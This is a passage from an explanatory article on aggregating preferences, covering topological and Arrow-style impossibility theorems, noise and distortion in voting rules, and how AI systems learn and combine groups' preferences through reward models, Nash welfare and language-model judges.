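2. The rule treats people alike, so k is the same whichever person turns. If one makes a full turn and then the other does, the town makes 2k turns.
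3. If both start in the same direction and turn together, unanimity requires the town to make exactly one turn.
4. We can gradually change "one after the other" into "together". A whole number can't change gradually, so 2k = 1, which is impossible.

With n people, the same argument gives nk = 1.

### Preferences that avoid the theorem

Chichilnisky and Heal (1983) showed that, for a broad class of connected spaces, such rules exist for every number of people exactly when the space of preferences is *contractible*, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. A circle isn't contractible because of the hole in its middle. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, strengthened the result for spaces of a finite type by showing that if a rule exists for even one group size above one, the space must be contractible. *On the homotopy type of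 choice spaces* (2018) finds the same condition for continuous majority functions, which must adopt any preference that more than half the group shares.

Removing a single direction from the circle makes it contractible. Lauwers reports that Heal interprets this as a limited agreement that nobody wants to move in that direction. If the missing direction is 0°, averaging the angles becomes continuous, but only because a small enough error can't cross the gap. It is still a poor rule for noisy data. People at 1° and 359° still get 180°, but if the system misestimates the second as 1°, the result moves to 1°, so an error of 2° changes the outcome by 179°.

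A stronger restriction on preferences limits the effect of estimation errors. If everyone wants more of both parks and roads, all the angles lie between 0° and 90°. If each estimate is then off by at most 5°, their average is also off by at most 5°. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* (Chichilnisky, 1991) shows that several spaces of preferences with a single best point are also contractible. These spaces might suit people who each have an ideal budget.

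### Is continuity the right demand?

Continuity depends on which preferences count as close. Lauwers points out that it has little content for a short list of candidates, where two rankings are either the same or clearly different. If no two different rankings count as close, every rule is continuous. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) replaces continuity with a monotonicity condition and derives a topological requirement for finite menus where people may be indifferent between options.

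Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, constructs continuous rules that turn people's preferences into a utility function for the group, treat people alike and satisfy strong Pareto. Huang argues that aggregation doesn't cause the jump, which appears only when the utilities are discarded and the ranking is kept.

As the angle between two people's directions increases past 180°, the sum of their arrows shrinks to zero and then grows on the other side, so its direction jumps even though the sum changes smoothly. Suppose a person's utility from a step of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction they want. With directions 179° apart, the best step has a total utility of 0.017 and the opposite step has −0.017, so reversing the town's direction lowers total utility by only 0.035. This calculation gives both people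 arrows of equal length, which assumes that they care equally, and rankings can't justify that assumption.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to let the group be completely indifferent when people's preferences cancel out. This restores continuity only if indifference counts as close to other preferences. If it is isolated from them, a continuous rule can't move from another preference to indifference, and the theorem still applies.

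### Arrow's theorem with random voters

On a finite menu, pairwise majorities can form a cycle. If a third of people rank the options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. By Arrow's theorem, any rule for three or more options that avoids cycles, respects unanimity and satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* must be a dictatorship. Here, independence means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Lauwers describes a 1993 proof by Baryshnikov that links this result to Chichilnisky's by representing Arrow's rankings as a sphere, which isn't contractible either.

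With three options and n voters who each choose one of the six rankings at random, Arrow's theorem implies only that a cycle has probability at least 6^(−n), which is about 10^(−78) for 100 voters. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) proves a stronger result. If an independent rule differs from every dictatorship with probability at least ε, and ranks each option above each other option with probability at least ε, then the probability of a cycle has a positive lower bound that depends only on ε. Under pairwise majority with three options, that probability approaches about 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

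The only independent rules that never produce cycles divide the options into blocks, always rank the blocks in the same order, and have a dictator for every block of three or more options. Mossel proved that an independent rule that very rarely produces cycles must be close to one of these. His bound is extremely weak, because it guarantees only that a rule at distance ε from all of them produces a cycle with probability at least exp(−C/ε^21), for some constant C. Kalai's earlier theorem gives a much better bound for three options, but only for rules that rank each option above each other option exactly half the time. Mossel expected the correct general bound to be a fixed power of ε, and *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) later presented a tight version.

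Uniformly random rankings represent a population with no shared leaning, or data that are pure noise. Mossel extends the theorem to voters for whom each ranking is as likely as its reverse, but most real groups lean one way on some comparisons.

### Which failures noise removes

*Smoothed analysis* allows for such leanings. An adversary chooses everyone's true preferences, and independent noise then changes each ranking. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, found that the worst-case probability of a majority cycle either falls exponentially as the number of voters grows or doesn't approach zero. It falls exponentially if no mixture of the possible noisy preferences contains a cycle, even one with ties. In the example with three equal groups, noise that reduces each majority from 67% to 60% leaves the cycle in place, and adding voters equally to all three groups makes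 the cycle more certain.

No rule can always choose a single winner while treating voters alike and options alike, since two voters with opposite preferences can create a tie that the rule has no basis for breaking. Xia shows that this conflict becomes rare as the number of voters, n, grows. With standard tie-breaking methods, its probability can still be of order n^(−1/2). Another method considers only the rankings whose count no other ranking shares and breaks ties using the most common of these. For four options, it reduces the probability to order n^(−6).

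*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) explains the pattern geometrically. Each possible election is a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Noise almost always moves the election away from violations that occur only at or near the boundaries where the winner changes, but if violations of a criterion fill a whole region, small noise leaves the election inside it.

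| Criterion | Where violations occur | Effect of noise in large groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small group can't change the winner | Near boundaries | Violations become rare |
| An option that beats every other head to head wins | In whole regions, for rules such as plurality and Borda | Violations can persist |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | In whole regions | Violations can persist |

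A "small group" here means one much smaller than √n. Among 10,000 people, that is far fewer than 100. The guarantee can also require a very large number of voters. If the least likely change to a ranking becomes a tenth as likely, the general bound requires 1,000 times as many voters. Flanigan and colleagues obtain better rates for plurality and Borda in a model where large changes to a ranking are rare, but some other rules still require a number of voters exponential in the number of options. They also show that noise avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, but only because of a technicality in the definition of dictatorship.

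Real elections fit the general pattern. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) checked 315 election profiles for cases in which an option beat every other head to head but lost the election. Plurality avoided this failure in 96.8% of profiles, Borda in 92.4% and veto, which picks the option with the fewest last places, in 74.2%. Under every rule tested, at most 0.6% of profiles had a voter who would have done better by staying home.

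An important limitation for a system that works from estimates is that these results test each criterion on the noisy rankings, not on the true preferences. If a large population is exactly tied, noise will usually produce a winner that a few people can't overturn, but the winner is still random.

### How noisy votes can reveal strength of preference

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) measure results by true utilities instead. Each voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the voter ranks x above y with probability σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]), the Bradley–Terry formula with the same consistency β for everyone. A rule's *distortion* is the highest possible ratio of the best option's average utility to the chosen option's, as the number of voters grows without limit.

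They study two rules that use all the comparisons. *Copeland* picks the option that wins the most pairwise majorities, and *Borda* gives options points according to their places in each ranking. For both, the distortion is at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many options there are. Majority voting between two options has half this bound.

| β | Chance of ranking an option worth 1 above one worth 0 | Bound for two options | Bound for Copeland and Borda |
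| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as voters become more consistent. Suppose 31% of people value B at 1 and A at 0, while 69% value A at 0.1 and B at 0. B's average utility is 4.5 times A's. With β = 10, A wins with 50.4% of the vote. With β = 1, A's supporters barely care and choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel and B wins with 55%. This noise helps because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Misrecording every answer at the same rate doesn't help, because those errors are unrelated to how much people care.

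The proof for two options also shows what a close contest can cost. Let x and y have average utilities U_x and U_y. The slope of the probability curve is at most β/4, and the curve bends upward for negative differences, so x's expected vote share is at most

½ + (β/4)U_x − cU_y, where c = (1 − e^(−β))/(2(1 + e^(−β))).

If x wins a majority, this must be at least ½, so U_y is at most β/(4c) times U_x, which is the bound in the table. If x wins only because the recorded share is too high by s, the limit on U_y rises by s/c. With β = 5 and the 3.1-point margin for 1,000 answers, the increase is about 0.06. **Under this model, a sample can pick the wrong winner of a close contest without adding much to the worst-case loss.**

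With more options, a Copeland winner either beats the best option directly or beats some third option that beats the best one. Applying the two-option bound twice gives a bound of about 25 for β = 10, which a finer argument reduces to 10. This bound is nearly tight when β is large, because Copeland and Borda can then both have distortion close to β. Among rules that use only pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision, no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below about 5β/8. A randomized rule called *maximal lotteries* achieves the two-option bound for any set of options.

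Rules that use only first choices do much worse. Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 options. A group of 2% of people values one option at 1 and the other 99 at 0, and everyone else has the reverse values. The majority's votes split 99 ways, so plurality picks the option that only 2% want. Its distortion is 49, compared with a limit of about 5 for Copeland and Borda. Choosing a random voter's favorite can have distortion almost as large as the number of options.

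These guarantees assume that everyone is equally consistent. If people differ, more consistent voters count for more. Alipour and Goyal also question the use of ratios, because voters in the model respond to differences in value. If everyone values x at 0.1 and y at 0.01, x is ten times as good, but with β = 5, y still gets 39% of the vote.

The choice between Copeland, Borda and maximal lotteries can matter more when the system must keep its probabilities of choosing each option close to those of a reference policy. Alipour and Goyal cite work by Gölz and colleagues which found that Borda's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while that of maximal lotteries grows only linearly.

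## What happens when AI systems learn the preferences they aggregate

An AI system has to produce the estimates that earlier sections mostly took as given. It collects comparisons from several groups, fits a reward model (an estimate of utility) to each group's comparisons, combines the rewards with a rule such as a sum or the Nash product, and chooses a *policy*, which determines the answer to each request. Every step can add random error or bias, and more data reduces only the random error.

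### Pooling the groups creates a bias

Many systems don't separate the groups, and fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example of what this loses. Half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled answers split evenly on every pair, so a single model rates all three options alike and may pick A, which leaves half the population with nothing. With separate models, the Nash rule and maximin both pick B. (A sum still can't tell the options apart, because all three have the same total.)

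Fitting a single model also amounts to choosing a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that the usual training objectives often implement the Borda count, even when the designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 groups in three clusters with different preferences. Half the groups supplied between 150 and 3,000 comparisons each, and the other half supplied twice as many. The system then chose among 729 policies. Separate models for each group gave better choices as the data grew. Pooled models still fell well short of the best Nash welfare, whether they weighted every comparison equally or every group equally. More data also reduces a pooled model's random error, but one reward function can't represent three conflicting sets of preferences.

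### Scoring each policy by its plausible worst case

The method that did best in this simulation fits the groups' models jointly. It assumes that the system knows which group each comparison came from, that people answer sincerely, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that each group's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features plus a constant, and that the groups' weights differ but lie in a shared space of only r dimensions. For example, groups might weight hundreds of features differently only because they differ in how much they care about brevity, caution and formality. The comparisons must vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.

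The system draws a confidence region around each group's estimated weights. It scores each policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any weights in those regions would give it, then picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose policy A has an estimated welfare of 0.70, give or take 0.05, and policy B has 0.75, give or take 0.30. Maximizing estimated welfare would lead to B, but this system picks A because A's worst case is 0.65 and B's is 0.45.

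To see what this achieves, let J be true Nash welfare, Ĵ the cautious score, π* the best policy and π̂ the chosen one. The welfare loss is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest cautious score. The third is at most zero because, as long as the true weights lie in the confidence regions, the cautious score never exceeds the true welfare. **So the loss is at most the amount by which the cautious score underrates the best policy.**

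The general bound on welfare loss required every option's estimate to be within δ, since one badly overrated option could win. Here, the system gives a low score to an option it knows little about. The loss is at most 0.10 if A is truly best, however poorly the system has measured B, but it can reach 0.40 if B is best, so the data still have to cover the best policy well.

With n groups and m comparisons from each, the loss is at most proportional to

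C √[(r² + d r² log(d)/n + log(n/q))/m]

with probability at least 1 − q, where C is larger the less the data cover the best policy. Halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons from every group. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a multiple of C√(r/m), so the dependence on m can't be improved.

Adding groups helps because data from all of them are used to estimate the common dimensions. With d = 1,000, r = 3, q = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons per group, the square root in the joint formula is about 0.25 for 100 groups and 0.09 for 1,000, compared with about 0.32 when each group is fitted separately. With only ten groups it is 0.79, so pooling the data has no provable benefit. These figures omit unknown constant factors. The theorem also requires m, the number of comparisons per group, to be much larger than d, so each group must supply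 well over 1,000 comparisons however many groups there are.

The same rate holds for average utility and the worst-off group's utility. For Nash welfare, the hidden factor includes the ratio of the highest reward to the lowest, as in the general bound for power means. That ratio is finite only because the added constant keeps every reward above zero.

Comparisons can't reveal this constant, but its value can determine which policy wins. Suppose two policies are worth (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.1, −0.1) to two groups before the constant is added. With a constant of 1.1, they are worth (2, 0.2) and (1, 1), and the Nash rule selects the second. With a constant of 5, they are worth (5.9, 4.1) and (4.9, 4.9), and the rule selects the first because its product is 24.19 rather than 24.01. Larger constants bring the rule closer to a plain sum. In effect, the constant sets the disagreement point, so a wrong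 value introduces a bias that more comparisons won't correct.

### A Pareto guarantee of the strong kind

Zhong and colleagues show that a policy with nearly the best Nash welfare is also nearly Pareto efficient. Their guarantee relaxes strong rather than weak efficiency, and it means that no other policy is at least as good for every group and at least 1 + τ times as good for one of them. This is the no-loss test from the section on approximate efficiency, stated in percentages and applied to the true rewards. The guarantee covers only policies that don't randomize.

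The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If an alternative harms nobody and multiplies one group's reward by 1 + τ, it multiplies the geometric mean by at least (1 + τ)^(1/n). Suppose the best achievable Nash welfare is 1 + s times that of the chosen policy. Then

τ ≤ (1 + s)^n − 1.

With s = 1%, this limit is 10.5% for ten groups and 170% for 100. Keeping it at 10% requires an s of about 1% for ten groups and 0.1% for 100. Because the loss shrinks with the square root of the data, this tenfold reduction in s takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons per group, though the shared dimensions may reduce that number.

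This method maximizes a product, so a small percentage loss to one group can offset only a similarly small percentage gain to another. This avoids the fragility of the strong test. But the percentages depend on the arbitrary constant. If the constant puts all rewards between 4 and 6, a 10% gain on a reward of 5 is a quarter of the range.

Zhong and colleagues also consider cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent. For each pair of options, the system estimates how often each group prefers one to the other, and averages over groups. It then looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats by more than a margin ε, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. This lottery is a noisy version of the maximal lotteries in the section on rankings.

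Such a lottery can still put some probability on an option b that every group likes less than a. Let p be that probability and D the average margin by which groups prefer a to b, so that D is 0.5 if each group picks a over b 75% of the time. If each group's preferences are suitably consistent, moving b's probability to a would gain at least p²D. No change can gain more than ε, so p is at most √(ε/D). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 14% if each group picks a over b 75% of the time, and 71% if each does so only 51% of the time. Reducing either limit tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data.

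### Why Nash welfare is slow to learn by trial and error

Some systems keep learning after release by observing how people respond to their choices. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a system that chooses among K options T times, possibly at random, and after each choice observes only the chosen option's utility to each person. The system's *regret* is the total welfare it loses compared with using the best lottery over the options every time.

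For average utility, this is a standard problem in which regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. For Nash welfare, the geometric mean of n stakeholders' expected utilities, Zhang and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as T^((n−1)/n) when n is at least 2, and that no method can improve the dependence on T. The two rates are the same for two stakeholders, but with three or more, regret grows faster for Nash welfare. After a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the average regret per round is about 0.001 for average utility. For Nash welfare, it is about 0.01 with three stakeholders and 0.25 with ten.

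The slow rate comes from stakeholders who have almost nothing to gain. Suppose there are ten stakeholders and ten options, and nine of the stakeholders always get 1. The tenth gets 0.00001 on average from one option and 0 from the others. If utilities in each round are 0 or 1 and the system tries every option equally often for a million rounds, the good option will give the tenth stakeholder a 1 about once. The system can then hardly do better than an even lottery over the options, which gives that stakeholder 0.000001 on average. Compared with always choosing the good option, the lottery lowers average utility by less than a millionth, but it lowers the geometric mean from 0.32 to 0.25, because the geometric mean is extremely steep near zero.

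The geometric mean's worse regret rate doesn't mean that the Nash rule makes worse choices. When average utilities stay fixed, the product of utilities favors the same lotteries as the geometric mean, and earlier researchers had achieved √T regret for the product. The rates differ because the two measure a loss to someone who gets almost nothing differently. If everyone's expected utility stays above a fixed level, the analysis by Zhang and colleagues gives a rate of √T for the geometric mean too. That agrees with the 1/√m rate of Zhong and colleagues, who assume that rewards stay above zero.

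A harder version lets utilities vary arbitrarily between rounds and measures Nash welfare separately in each round. Here the system can't learn the best lottery if it sees only the utilities of the option it chose. In the proof, one stakeholder always gets a utility of 1. The other gets a utility of 1 from option 1 in 40% of rounds and from option 2 in 50%. The best lottery depends on how often both options would have succeeded in the same round. If they overlap in 30% of rounds, option 1 should get a probability of 20%, and if they overlap in 20%, it should get 31%. A system that tries one option per round never observes this overlap. Maximizing the sum of utilities doesn't have this problem because the sum depends only on the two success rates. If the system sees every option's utilities after each round, the regret for Nash welfare returns to √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

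### Learning the welfare function itself

A system might also infer the welfare function from past decisions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) considers a decision maker who judges options by a power mean of n stakeholders' utilities. The system knows the utilities but must learn the exponent, and perhaps each stakeholder's weight. The table shows how the number of examples needed grows with n.

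| What the decision maker provides | Known weights | Unknown weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A welfare score for each option | Doesn't grow with n | n log n |
| A choice between two options | log n | n log n |
| A choice that is recorded wrongly with probability ρ | log n/(1 − 2ρ)² | n log n/(1 − 2ρ)² |

Wrongly recorded choices are random errors here, so more data can overcome them. An error rate of 40%, for example, multiplies the number of examples needed by 25.

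The explicit guarantees are very loose. With 18 stakeholders and correctly recorded choices, the bound for known weights requires about 4 million choices to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learned function mispredicts at most 10 percentage points more often than the best power mean. The bound for unknown weights requires about 300 million.

Pardeshi and colleagues also ran simulations with the estimated utilities of 18 stakeholders in a food donation service. The learned weights came closer to the true ones as the amount of data grew. The exponent was harder to estimate when it was negative, possibly because changing a negative exponent has less effect on which choices the model predicts. Past decisions may therefore show that someone favors the worse off without showing how strongly.

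These results assume the utilities are correct, and Pardeshi and colleagues leave estimated utilities to future work. An error in the estimates can look like a value judgment. Suppose a decision maker who adds up utilities chooses (0.6, 0.4) over (0.9, 0.05). If the system estimates the second option as (0.9, 0.15), that option seems to have the higher total, and the decision maker seems to be giving priority to the worse off. If the same error recurs in other decisions, more examples will make the system more confident of the wrong conclusion.

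### Near-unanimous preferences magnify errors

In the opening section's example from Xu and Kankanhalli, a deviation of about 1% in one learned probability moved the prediction for an unseen pair by almost 50 percentage points. A general formula shows when this happens. If a Bradley–Terry model gives x a probability s of beating z, and z a probability t of beating y, then its prediction for x against y changes with s at the rate

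t(1 − t)/(1 − s − t + 2st)².

With s = 0.99 and t = 0.02, the rate is about 22. If s and t were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate would exceed 2 for about 7% of pairs and exceed 10 for about 0.3%. So the problem is rare in general but severe for strong preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that sensitivity near 0 and 1 occurs in any model whose probabilities rise smoothly from 0 to 1 with the difference in utility, not just in Bradley–Terry.

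Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it to prefer one animal to a second 99% of the time, and the second to a third at rates from 0 to 100% in 5-point steps. The data never compared the first animal with the third. After training, the model's preference between those two jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a comparatively small change in the data. But some of the large jumps occurred where the formula doesn't predict them. They suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the instability exists than that the formula explains it.

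Errors of this kind can change which option has the highest total utility. In the same example, one group's utility gap between x and z came out as either 9.2 or 3.9. If two other groups each prefer z by 4, x has the higher total in the first case and z in the second. A majority vote among the groups picks z both times.

More data reduces the random part of this error, but slowly. Measuring a utility gap to a given precision takes about 25 times as many comparisons when 99% of answers agree as when they are evenly split. Errors from training can remain even with unlimited data. Xu and Kankanhalli discuss weakening very strong preferences as one remedy. If the system capped probabilities at 95%, the first group's gap would be 2.9 in both cases. This stabilizes the sum but biases it against groups that do feel strongly. Another remedy is to have people rank three or more options at a time,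 which shrinks the sensitive region but makes the data more expensive to collect.

### When a language model does the judging

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that scores answers. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that changed the wording, format or order but not the content, so a reliable model would give every version the same score.

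For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance of scores across versions averaged 0.59 with two travelers and 1.10 with eight. Scoring identical text repeatedly gave a variance of only 0.42 with eight travelers. For low-quality plans, the variance fell as groups grew, probably because most scores were near the bottom of the scale. In one three-person plan, changing only the order of the travelers in the text moved one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

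That judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, so scoring the text again would neither reveal nor reduce the error. Averaging its scores over several orderings might help, but not if its scores favor the same traveler in every ordering.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the judge both estimating how satisfied each traveler would be and deciding how much weight each one gets. Suppose a plan gives two travelers satisfactions of 0.9 and 0.3. If the judge's weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the score rises from 0.60 to 0.66. The same change would have no effect if both satisfactions were 0.6, so unstable weights matter most when a plan satisfies travelers unequally.

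To measure the effect, they had Gemini-3-Flash state its weights and satisfaction estimates separately. With eight travelers, changes in the weights moved a score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across versions, and by 38% at the 95th percentile. Shifts of this size could change which of two similar plans ranks higher. But weight changes explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance, so most of the instability in these scores came from the satisfaction estimates.

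It is also unclear how much larger groups worsen the weighting problem. In the paper's model, the variance due to weights is proportional to n²/(n − 1) times the variance of a single weight. The factor n²/(n − 1) grows with n, but the average weight is 1/n, so the variance due to weights would shrink as groups grew if each weight varied by a constant percentage. In the data, however, the typical variation rose from 5% of a weight with two travelers to 11% with eight.

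The paper's remedy is to fix the weights before the judge sees any plan, giving more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet, and to estimate each traveler's satisfaction separately. With the satisfaction estimates unchanged, fixed weights lowered the variance for eight travelers from 0.96 to 0.75, and equal weights lowered it to 0.72. For two travelers, neither made much difference. Fixed weights can also repeat the same error in every plan's evaluation. In the paper's example, a traveler with many requirements gets a weight of 0.67 and one with few gets 0.09, so the second traveler is always undervalued if 0.09 is too low.

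Zheng and colleagues then trained a model with their scoring method and with three alternatives, and tested the results on 650 new travel tasks.

| Scoring method used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights, separate satisfaction estimates | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Fixed quality criteria | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.2 |
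| No further training | 6.17 | 48.1 |

The new method's fairness advantage over the overall score grew from 3% on easy tasks to 11% on hard ones, but its utility advantage fell from 11% to 6%. The method also checks facts with software tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fixed weights. All the evidence comes from travel planning.

### Comparing the rules themselves

Using ranks avoids the problem of unknown utility scales. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) scores a policy by the share of all possible policies that a person finds worse. The Borda count adds up these shares, while the goal of a rule called quantile fairness is a policy that ranks high for everyone.

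In the experiments, which judged policies by fairness, quantile fairness did especially well. The experiments also illustrated a weakness of rules that maximize a welfare function: their results depend on the scale of the rewards.

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the system has learned everyone's rewards accurately, except for an unknown zero and scale. Ranking the policies removes errors of scale but can magnify other errors. If one person's rewards from the possible policies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, overestimating one policy's reward by 0.02 can move it from the middle of the ranking to the 84th percentile. They also leave out anyone who is indifferent among all policies, but noisy estimates would probably give such a person full influence. The same thing happens when a system divides utilities by their estimated range.

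None of these studies directly tests how the criteria compare under estimation error. Zhong and colleagues vary the amount of data, but every method in their main simulation has Nash welfare as its objective. Alamdari and colleagues compare different rules but leave out estimation error. Pardeshi and colleagues add noise to the decision maker's judgments but not to the utilities. A direct test would take preferences learned from real people, add errors of known size, and measure how much worse off each rule's choices leave the stakeholders. It would also need to test independent and shared errors separately.
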